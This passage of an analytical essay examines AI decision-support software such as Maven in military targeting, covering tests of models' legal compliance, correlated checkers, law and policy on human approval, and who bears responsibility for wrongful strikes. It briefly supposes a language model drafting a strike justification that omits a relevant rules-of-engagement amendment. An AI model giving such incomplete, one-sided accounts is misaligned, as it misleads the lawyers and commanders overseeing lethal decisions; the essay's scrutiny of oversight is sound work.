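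Drinkall's three models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not apply to models released in 2026. He used publicly available versions and does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use behave. Scale AI, for example, has tuned a version of Llama 3 to draft military courses of action, and the tuning could make it better or worse at following the law. The gap between models also matters when a force changes supplier. In April, Newsmax reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to replace Anthropic's Claude in Maven. A replacement would mean repeating any legal test of Maven that was done with Claude.

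### Does Maven write legal justifications?

The claim that Maven drafts legal justifications for strikes is hard to confirm. Newsmax's description of the system doesn't mention legal drafting. Maven can now answer questions in ordinary language, and a general-purpose language model can draft a legal memo on request, so Maven could still have this function. But that isn't evidence that US forces rely on it for legal review.

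If an armed force did use software this way, the kind of document it asked for would matter. A model that drafts a justification starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful and looks for supporting reasons, and a busy lawyer might sign what it writes. In version 2, the model could accurately explain that the vehicle is a military objective and that the expected civilian harm is low, but leave out the amendment. In version 3, it could write a sound argument for attacking a vehicle beside a barracks.

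Asking the model for the strongest objection to the strike would be more useful. The model could quote each rule that might forbid the strike, with the date of the message, and list the facts that nobody has confirmed recently. A lawyer could then check the quotations against the ROE. The model could still miss the relevant rule, so the unit would need to test it with planted conflicts, as it would test operators.

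### What Palantir reportedly built after Minab

After the school strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to an unnamed source quoted by Hindustan Times. The tools flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed and check for factors that would disqualify the target.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a short news item that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence to targeting and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

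The open-source material may be the most valuable of these changes, because a search of public sources could have found the school and contradicted the official database. A tool that only reread the database, without checking the record's age, would have returned the same naval facility.

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets on its own, so commanders can set aside its new flags as they reportedly set aside the old alerts. Maven also cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building as a school and nobody updates the record, other systems that use the record will still treat the building as military. The reports give no figures for how many wrong targets the tools catch or how many valid ones they flag by mistake.

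A tool can also catch more errors if it runs on every target, not just those a reviewer already doubts. According to Albergotti, human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly refer the target for computer-vision analysis that compares satellite images over time. It is unclear whether anyone requested this at Minab. Suppose reviewers notice 10% of wrong targets and the image analysis detects 90% of those it receives. Referring only suspicious targets would then find 9% of the errors, while analyzing every target would find at least 90%.

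### Checkers that share a mistake

The main objection to adding a second checker is that it may make the same mistakes as the first one. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that each checker misses a conflict, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose each checker misses 20% of conflicts, and 1,000 recommendations include 20 conflicts. One checker misses four on average. If two checkers' errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), together they miss 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 2.4. If they always miss the same conflicts (ρ = 1), they miss four, so the second checker catches no additional conflicts.

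Adding more checkers that rely on the same database does not catch conflicts caused by its errors. Suppose five of the 20 conflicts come from wrong database entries, as in version 3. Every checker that relies on the database misses all five, and each independently catches 80% of the other 15. The last row of the table replaces one of these checkers with one that uses fresh images and catches 60% of both kinds of conflict. All the figures are invented.

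| Checks | Missed because of wrong entries | Other conflicts missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One using the database | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Two using the database | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Three using the database | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| One using the database and one using fresh images | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The total never falls below five while every checker relies on the database, however many checkers the force adds. The fresh images help more than two further checks of the old record, even though the checker who uses them is less accurate on everything else.

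A software checker can share a model, as well as data, with the system it checks. If a language model misreads a rule when it recommends a strike, a second copy may misread it too. A different company's model could help, and the large differences in Drinkall's results suggest that models do not all behave alike. But average rates do not show whether two models fail on the same cases. To find out, a force would have to test both models on the same planted conflicts between recommendations and rules, and count how many they both miss.

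Lawyers can lose their independence in the same way. A lawyer who reads only Maven's summary of a target cannot notice what the summary omits. To check the facts independently, lawyers need the original images, the dates of the records and someone to call who knows the area. Such a check takes longer than the ten minutes in the staffing estimate, so the force would need more lawyers or fewer targets.

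Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If one checker wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, it holds up 49 of them. Two checkers whose false alarms are independent would hold up about 96. Someone has to resolve each flag. If that person is the hurried commander who wanted the strike, the extra check may achieve very little.

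## What do law and policy require of the person who approves?

Most law and policy on military AI requires a person to exercise judgment, and several documents also call for training in how the software works. None of the documents discussed here sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation. Few mention the rules of engagement, so an operator could meet nearly all their requirements and still not know about the overnight amendment in version 2 of the vehicle example.

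### What IHL already requires

IHL places its duties on people and states, whatever software they use. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed. When a person chooses the target, as with an AI-DSS, people can complete all four tasks before anyone fires.

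In version 3, where the school is recorded as a barracks, the force fails at the second task if nobody asks how old the record is. Sari notes that the US Defense Department's law of war manual lists reviewing the information's accuracy and reliability first among the feasible precautions. In version 2, the operator could complete all four tasks and still approve a forbidden strike, because the vehicle is a military objective and the strike breaks only the ROE.

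Article 83 of the protocol also requires authorities who take on responsibility for applying the treaties in wartime to be "fully acquainted with the text". This refers to the text of the treaties, so an officer could meet the requirement without having read the day's orders.

The law is less clear on time, because what is feasible depends partly on "humanitarian and military considerations". The advocacy group Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting hurry to excuse skipping precautions. A commander could reply that speed is itself a military consideration. That reply is persuasive when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but much less so when it is a building that has been in a target database for years.

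### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. A Pentagon official told him that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the requirement quoted above does not say that a person must approve each strike.

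The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and the applicable ROE, and it provides for operator training. It is one of the few policies to mention the ROE, but it doesn't explain how operators should find out when the ROE have changed.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to an AI-DSS. The directive covers weapon systems, and Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them. The directive defines an operator as a person who "operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*). A staff officer who approves a target on a map operates neither, so on a narrow reading the directive does not cover the officer or the software.

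On a broader reading, the directive does cover AI-DSS. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system allows for functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator, which is much of what an AI-DSS does. Coverage then depends on whether targeting software on one network and a missile on another count as a single weapon system.

Even if the narrow reading is correct, US policy requires human judgment, because the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines for AI in general also call for "appropriate levels of judgment". The main difference is that an AI-DSS would be exempt from the directive's special reviews, which check whether a weapon's design leaves room for that judgment.

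A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That deadline fell in September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. If a new version still covers only weapon systems, the same uncertainty about Maven will remain.

### Approving a strike or monitoring one

Bloomberg also reviewed the joint targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The document is unclassified, but the military has not released it. It tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war and the relevant ROE, whatever automated tools they use. According to Bloomberg, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

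The doctrine describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current practice.

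A change from approval to monitoring would matter a great deal to an operator who is short of time. A strike they have not finished checking does not go ahead if the system needs their approval, but if they can only monitor and intervene, it goes ahead unless they stop it.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, is mainly a plan for faster adoption. It directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which limits the conditions suppliers can set but adds no requirements for operators. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military used in its operations against Iran, had insisted on one such condition, that humans should make the final decision to use force.

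### Allied policies on training

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, not just weapons. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use such systems or approve their use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of those systems and can reduce the risk of automation bias.

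Such training would not cover the current ROE. The declaration is also not legally binding, and Human Rights Watch objects that initiatives like it use abstract language about responsibility that can obscure duties states already have.

British policy from 2022 rejects weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", and says that "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for AI applications that people can appropriately understand. An army could satisfy both by training its operators well on the software, even if it left them very little time to use that training.

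Human Rights Watch reports that the British army tested a prototype called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A person reportedly remains in the loop. If the system removes only the time people spent copying data, their review could be as good as before, but the term "context-appropriate" does not specify how many of the remaining minutes are for review.

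### What the UN talks decided

The UN talks in Geneva concern a different kind of system. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these systems as weapons that, once a person activates them, select and attack a target without anyone having to approve the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

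A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from December 2025, characterises such a weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". An AI decision-support system that leaves the selection to a person therefore falls outside the talks, however little that person checks its recommendations.

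It is less clear whether systems with an automatic mode count as autonomous. Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair recorded the understanding that this depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript. A system like Patriot, which can fire automatically or with an operator's approval, could then count as autonomous even while an operator approves every shot. Maven on its own would not, because it has no weapon.

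Some ideas in the December draft would nevertheless be useful for decision support. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a human assessment of legal obligations, understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias. It would limit the duration of an operation and the number of autonomous engagements, but not how quickly a person can be required to review a target.

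The final report is weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), it keeps the requirement for human control and judgment but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The loss of explainability affects human checks most directly, since operators have difficulty questioning an output if they cannot find out what produced it.

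The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a further limit that bears on version 3. It would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. An AI-DSS can recommend striking the same bus from an old record, but the proposal would not have applied to that recommendation even if states had accepted it, because it covered autonomous weapons.

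The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a text to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions was still on the screen at about 2 a.m. By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

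Løvold blames both countries in his headline, though his account of the last hours mostly describes Russian objections. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible.

None of this gives the operator of an AI-DSS a new right or duty. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. Those wider discussions do cover decision support. The UN General Assembly arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, but these cannot impose rules on armed forces.

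### A stricter rule for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act requires more of civilian organisations. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation that uses one, such as software that sorts job applications, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

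The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes because, according to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. But the Act is more explicit than IHL about the overseer. A company that lets an untrained clerk supervise its recruitment software would breach a specific rule, whereas proving that an army gave an operator too little training to verify a target means arguing about what was feasible.

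The competence rule, applied to targeting by analogy, could require the operator in version 2 to know the current ROE, and the data rule could require someone to recheck the record in version 3. The Act sets no minimum review time, although the "necessary support" it requires for overseers could reasonably include time.

### Does decision support need its own rules?

The Pentagon holds that existing law is enough because humans make every lethal decision. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The best argument for this position is that commanders who cannot blame the software have a reason to demand good information before approving anything. The position also lets the amount of judgment vary, which is sensible when one crew has a minute to react to a missile and another has a week to plan a strike. But responsibility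 motivates people to check only what they suspect, so it would not help in version 2.

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet certain conditions. One is human control over speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users". It argues that IHL presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment, and that AI can undermine all of these. Its evidence includes the 20-second reviews that one Israeli officer described, but the argument would still hold if such reviews were rare.

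Specific rules would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count recommendations but can't measure whether judgment was "appropriate". For example, a limit of 40 recommendations per operator in an eight-hour shift would allow an average of at least 12 minutes for each.

Under a moratorium, staff would go back to manual targeting, which also produces errors. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for example by automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. The proposed ban might allow this, since software that only flags possible problems with a target is arguably not the basis for choosing it. States would need to settle this before adopting the wording.

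Others think existing IHL is sufficient if armed forces apply it. bdnews24 (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others have used this argument against new rules for autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and states should choose their own methods of human control. The argument also applies easily to decision support, where a person still selects the target.

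Sari, who was also writing about autonomous weapons, gives a better reason than Russia does. He argues that rules matched to today's division of work between people and machines will quickly become outdated, and that a badly considered definition of human judgment could be worse than none, though he supports translating general principles into concrete performance requirements. Unlike such rules, the duty to verify applies to any technology. A force that took it seriously would have looked for a recent image of the school in Minab, even without a rule about AI.

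That weakens the case for new rules for version 3, where IHL already requires what it should and a specific rule would mainly make neglect easier to prove. A limit on each operator's workload, however, would add real protection, because "feasible" gives the force that sets the pace a good deal of discretion over how much time operators have. For version 2, a treaty is probably the wrong tool, since a commander could immediately order that nobody approve a strike before confirming that they have read the latest ROE message.

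The table compares what each instrument requires. The entries for the April doctrine are based on Bloomberg's account, and the entries for the UN talks are based on the December 2025 draft.

| Instrument | Does it cover AI-DSS? | Approval by a person | Competence | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHL (Additional Protocol I) | Yes | People who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target | Knowledge of the treaties, not the ROE | Whatever is feasible |
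| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Disputed | "Appropriate" judgment, not necessarily approval of each strike | Operator training | No minimum |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Yes | Current practice, but it foresees monitoring instead | Warning against over-reliance | None reported |
| Political Declaration (2023, not binding) | Yes | No general rule for each strike | Training on the system and on automation bias | No minimum |
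| British policy (2022) | Yes | "Context-appropriate" involvement in weapons | Appropriate understanding of the system | No minimum |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | "Judgment and care", not necessarily approval | Understandable AI applications | No minimum |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | Not if a person selects the target | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control | Training and measures against automation bias | No minimum |
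| EU AI Act | No, it excludes military use | Oversight, usually not approval of each output | Competence, training and authority | No minimum |

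## Who is responsible when the operator could not have seen the conflict?

A Pentagon official has said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command. In version 2 of the vehicle example, the operator approved a strike 180 metres from a listed site without knowing that an overnight amendment had reserved such strikes for a higher commander. Responsibility therefore covers the operator, whoever wrote the amendment, whoever should have passed it on, and whoever decided how many recommendations each operator would handle. The operator broke an order but probably committed no war crime, and most of the blame lies with whoever left them uninformed.

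### Breaking an order and committing a war crime

Rules of engagement are orders, so the military law of the operator's own country governs a breach. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice contains three offences that could apply. Someone who violates a lawful general order, which a senior authority publishes to a whole force, can be guilty without knowing the order exists. Someone who disobeys any other lawful order is guilty only if they knew about it. Dereliction of duty covers people who neglect a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about.

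The operator's legal position therefore depends partly on who issued the amendment and in what form. If it was a general order, ignorance is no defence, although the commander could still decide not to prosecute. Otherwise a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had heard of the amendment or had neglected a duty to check for new messages. Armed forces can also reprimand people without a trial. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

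War crimes are serious violations of IHL. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists crimes such as intentionally attacking civilians, but not breaches of a force's own ROE. The vehicle in version 2 is a military objective no matter which commander approves the strike, so no one is responsible for a war crime unless the strike causes clearly excessive harm to civilians.

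### What the operator has to know

Version 3 is more serious because children are behind the wall that the database lists as part of a barracks. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates this mental element. An operator who believes the building is a barracks does not know that the strike will kill children.

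In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a similar case. A drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle, and its operator approves the request to fire. Coco concludes that the operator's failure to recognise the error would probably negate both knowledge that the victims were civilians and intent to attack them.

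The crime of causing excessive incidental harm is even harder to prove. According to a footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the attacker must actually have judged that the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An operator who accepted the software's low damage estimate did not make that judgment.

Awkwardly, this makes an operator harder to convict the more completely they trust the software. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that knowledge should include wilful blindness, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected an error and deliberately avoided looking. Coco notes that no ICC judgment had adopted this reading, and that even such an operator might not have intended to attack civilians.

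Some courts have not required knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, following a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A reckless attacker accepts the possibility of hitting civilians without being certain of it. That standard could cover an operator who noticed that the barracks entry was nine years old and approved the strike anyway, but it would not cover one who had no reason to doubt the entry.

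Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that ordinary carelessness is generally not enough for a war crime. States deliberately set the threshold high. A negligence standard would cover more of the people who design and deploy these systems carelessly, but it would also expose a tired operator to a war crimes trial for missing one line on a screen.

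### Mistakes of law and superior orders

Ignorance of criminal law is a much weaker defence than ignorance of the facts. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime does not excuse it, unless the mistake means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Suppose an operator knows that a fighter has surrendered, but believes the law still allows an attack on him because nobody is free to guard him. The operator knows every relevant fact and is wrong only about the law, so the mistake is not a defence.

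The operator in version 2 also does not know a rule, but that rule is an order, and breaking it is not an international crime. Article 32 therefore does not apply. Whether their ignorance excuses them depends on military law.

Article 33 deals with the opposite problem, a soldier who commits a crime by obeying an order. The order relieves them of responsibility only if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

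An AI-DSS is neither a government nor a superior, so its recommendation is not an order, and an operator cannot rely on Article 33 merely because the software proposed the strike. Article 33 could apply if a commander ordered staff to approve every recommendation above a certain confidence score, because the operator would then be obeying the commander. A court would have to decide whether that order was manifestly unlawful.

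The Israeli military court that tried members of the border police for killing civilians at Kafr Qasim in 1956 described such orders as having a black flag flying over them as a warning. An order to fire at the vehicle in version 1, which has a red cross on its roof, fits that description. In versions 2 and 3, the screen shows no comparable warning. The test depends, in effect, on whether the conflict was visible, so it gives an operator no reason to look for hidden ones.

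### Can a commander reasonably rely on the software?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An operator with the authority to approve a strike seems to fit this description. However, some states declared when they joined the protocol that certain precautions bind only officers above a particular level. The commander who delegated the authority may have planned the attack or set the conditions for it, and so may share the duty.

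Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that the duty to verify a target does not guarantee a correct result. Commanders must use the most effective means reasonably available, obtain more information if in doubt, and attack only once convinced that the target is military. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. His example is the 2003 Iraq war, when US forces reportedly attacked buildings because a senior Iraqi figure was probably inside. Part of the evidence came from intercepted satellite phones, which can change hands.

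Lawyers judge a commander's decision, especially on proportionality, by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this as the decision a trained and competent commander would make under similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. A commander who makes a reasonable decision based on false information meets the standard, even if the result is terrible.

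Relying on software can be reasonable. Commanders have always depended on reports they could not check in person, and Quéguiner accepts that they cannot have personal knowledge of every target. A commander who knows how often an AI-DSS misidentifies vehicles in the local terrain, and whose staff compare its output with recent imagery, may have better grounds for a decision than one relying on a single informant.

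But a recommendation is evidence only about what the system assesses. If the AI-DSS identifies vehicles and estimates damage but has no access to the current ROE, its recommendation is not evidence of whether the ROE permit the strike, and a commander would be wrong to treat it as clearance under them. In version 2, a reasonable commander would therefore have arranged some other way for operators to learn about the amendment.

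Numbers can make a commander's reliance on the software look more careful than it is, and the software's early estimate can anchor the commander's own judgment. Dorsey discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure for expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. In version 3, the software expects no civilian deaths, so the strike would fall below any cut-off and no higher commander would review it.

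The standard could also weaken over time. It depends on what competent commanders do, so if nearly all of them come to accept the software's estimates without question, doing so will begin to look reasonable. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal. A court could resist this by asking what the commander knew about the system's errors instead of whether other commanders would have done the same.

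Those errors raise a difficult question of knowledge. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes knowing that the system misidentifies 5% of its targets, with independent errors. The chance that at least one target is wrong is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The commander is almost certain that some strike will hit the wrong target, but thinks each strike has only a 5% chance of doing so. That is well short of the near-certainty that the ICC has required for awareness of a consequence. A commander who hopes that every target is a fighter also does not intend to attack civilians. Recklessness fits the case better, but a court would still have to decide whether the 5% risk was justified, since human intelligence has errors too.

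### When the commander answers for someone else's crime

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. They are responsible if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

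Article 28 holds commanders to a "should have known" standard, which is lower than the knowledge Article 30 requires, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. In version 2, there is no crime. In version 3, the operator's ignorance probably prevents the killing of the children from being a war crime, so the commander may escape liability as well.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses the war in Gaza as a case study of an "accountability chasm" that has opened as forces rely more on AI-DSS. Some lawyers would close it with strict liability, which makes a person liable without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt command responsibility and the rules on assisting a crime. This would keep some connection between punishment and fault, but the ICC could do it only to a limited extent, because its statute requires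 judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy.

A commander's own fault is sometimes easier to establish. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before, dismisses the concern under pressure for results, and deploys it again. The weapon then destroys a school. If recklessness is enough under the applicable law, the general could be guilty as a perpetrator, even without proof that a subordinate committed a crime. The equivalent for an AI-DSS would be a commander who had received several reports that records were outdated and kept approving strikes based on those records.

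### Those who set the pace and those who built the system

The operator in version 2 might have read the amendment if the unit had held a briefing, and the unit might have held one if its superiors had not ordered twice as many strikes with the same staff. Human Rights Watch argues that self-imposed haste is no excuse, but that argument applies to the force as a whole and does not by itself show that the person who set the schedule is criminally liable.

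That person may be a civilian, such as a defence minister. Article 28 protects civilian superiors more than military commanders. Unless they were effectively acting as military commanders, civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who never asked whether operators had time to read the ROE might be grossly irresponsible and still not meet this test. Parliaments and voters can remove a minister on much less evidence.

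IHL may still apply to these earlier decisions. Article 57(1) requires constant care for civilians in all "military operations", and Quéguiner argues that this is a separate duty, broader than the rules on attacks. It covers activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. On that reading, the duty could apply to staff who maintain a target database or decide how many people will check it, well before anyone plans a particular strike. Quéguiner also says that accelerated procedures for targets that suddenly appear must allow practical precautions.

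Developers are further from the decision. Coco notes that the makers of autonomous weapons typically have no legal duty of care towards the people who use the weapons or may be hit by them, so prosecutors would probably need to prove intentional or reckless programming. A supplier would bear considerable responsibility if it knew its product was showing operators an old version of the ROE and hid this to keep a contract. It would have a reasonable defence if it delivered software with no connection to the ROE because the customer never ordered one, and made that limitation clear.

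Lawyers and philosophers have proposed ways to hold more of these people responsible. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that Luciano Floridi favours strict or risk-based collective liability for those who design, deploy or supervise a system, if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Alice Giannini suggests that systemic indifference to civilian harm, built into a design or its oversight, could be treated as a substitute for intent. These proposals suit compensation better than criminal punishment, because a company can insure against paying for harm it took reasonable care to avoid, while an engineer cannot insure against a criminal record.

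Gabriel Hallevy would go further and let AI systems themselves bear criminal liability, as corporations can. Coco agrees with most scholars, who reject this because an AI system has no guilty mind and cannot experience punishment. Convicting the AI-DSS in version 2 would also not help ensure that operators hear about future amendments.

### How a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

International law treats what soldiers do as the conduct of their state, even if they disobey orders. A state is responsible if that conduct breaches one of its international obligations. International law does not generally require proof that a particular person was at fault, although some obligations do. Article 25 of the Rome Statute says that the statute's rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states.

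Suppose that, in version 3, one analyst noticed the school's playground but wrote a note in the wrong system, another trusted the existing entry, a manager postponed replacing the database, and the operator saw "barracks". None of them intended to harm children, and perhaps none was even reckless. Yet the force as a whole could feasibly have discovered the school, and it may have breached its duty to verify by failing to do so. The UN mission's finding of inadequate verification at Minab likewise did not depend on identifying who approved the strike.

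Quéguiner argues that breaches of the rules on precautions entail international responsibility, and he describes a separate level of liability for each link in the decision chain. Intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and planners for wrong decisions made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines whether the conduct of more autonomous weapons can count as an "act" at all for the purposes of individual or state responsibility. This problem mostly does not arise with an AI-DSS, because a soldier approves the strike and the state is responsible for what its soldiers do.

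Version 2 normally creates no international responsibility, because a state's ROE are its own internal orders. There are two exceptions. If the 300-metre limit came from an agreement with the host country, the strike may breach that agreement. And if headquarters issued the amendment because it had learned that hundreds of displaced people were sheltering at the listed site, the force had information that could make the strike disproportionate, even though the operator knew about neither the people nor the amendment.

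State responsibility can fill a gap in the law, and a responsible state owes reparation, which may include compensation. But victims often have trouble obtaining compensation because states are usually immune from lawsuits in foreign courts and must consent before an international court can hear a case against them.

### Is the operator to blame?

A person can be morally to blame for something that is not a crime, and the reverse is also possible. The argument for excusing the operator in version 2 is short:

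1. Blame for a wrong requires knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The operator had neither.
3. So the operator is not to blame.

The claim that the operator lacked control is the easiest to attack, because the operator was free to press the reject button. But if blame requires both knowledge and control, an operator who lacked either is not to blame. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle has full control of the syringe, but we do not normally blame the nurse for what was in the bottle.

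A better reply is that ignorance can be someone's fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which blinds the child. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have learned of it from the latest medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure to read the journal from the later act done in ignorance, and asks how far blame for the first carries over to the second. An operator who ignored the amendment in their inbox is in much the same position.

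Philosophers disagree about how often ignorance is culpable. Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, and that this blame must trace back to something they did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, an operator who skipped a briefing without realising they ought to attend would not be to blame. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, for example if it came from laziness or overconfidence. FitzPatrick's view fits military life better, since armed forces tell people their duties and expect them to know them.

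Even on FitzPatrick's view, the blame may belong to someone else. Everything depends on why the operator had not read the amendment.

| Why the operator did not know | Who is mainly to blame for the ignorance |
|---|---|
| They skipped the briefing that covered the amendment | The operator |
| They knew the rules had changed overnight but did not look | The operator, unless they had no time |
| The briefing left the amendment out | The officer who prepared it |
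| The unit had cancelled briefings to keep up with its targets | The commander, and anyone above who demanded that pace |
| The message never reached the operator's network | The staff who distribute the ROE |
| The software displayed yesterday's rules as current | Whoever maintains the rules, and the supplier if it hid the fault |
| A server failed for ten minutes despite good maintenance | Possibly nobody |

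Only the first two rows give the operator a large share of the blame. In the others, someone else knows more about the risk and has more power to reduce it. A commander knows that rules change at night, while an operator who has never missed an amendment may have no reason to consider the possibility. An operator could still share some blame in these rows. For example, an operator who has worked without briefings for weeks should realise that they may be missing new rules and tell a superior.

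Villar argues more broadly that when an AI-DSS generates target profiles, operators without situational awareness cannot exercise due care, so their approval does not show that anyone did. If she is right, a force cannot transfer its duty of care to operators by asking for their approval. Her argument is strongest for version 3, where the context is missing. In version 2, an operator could have exercised due care if somebody had given them one more sentence.

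### The responsibility gap

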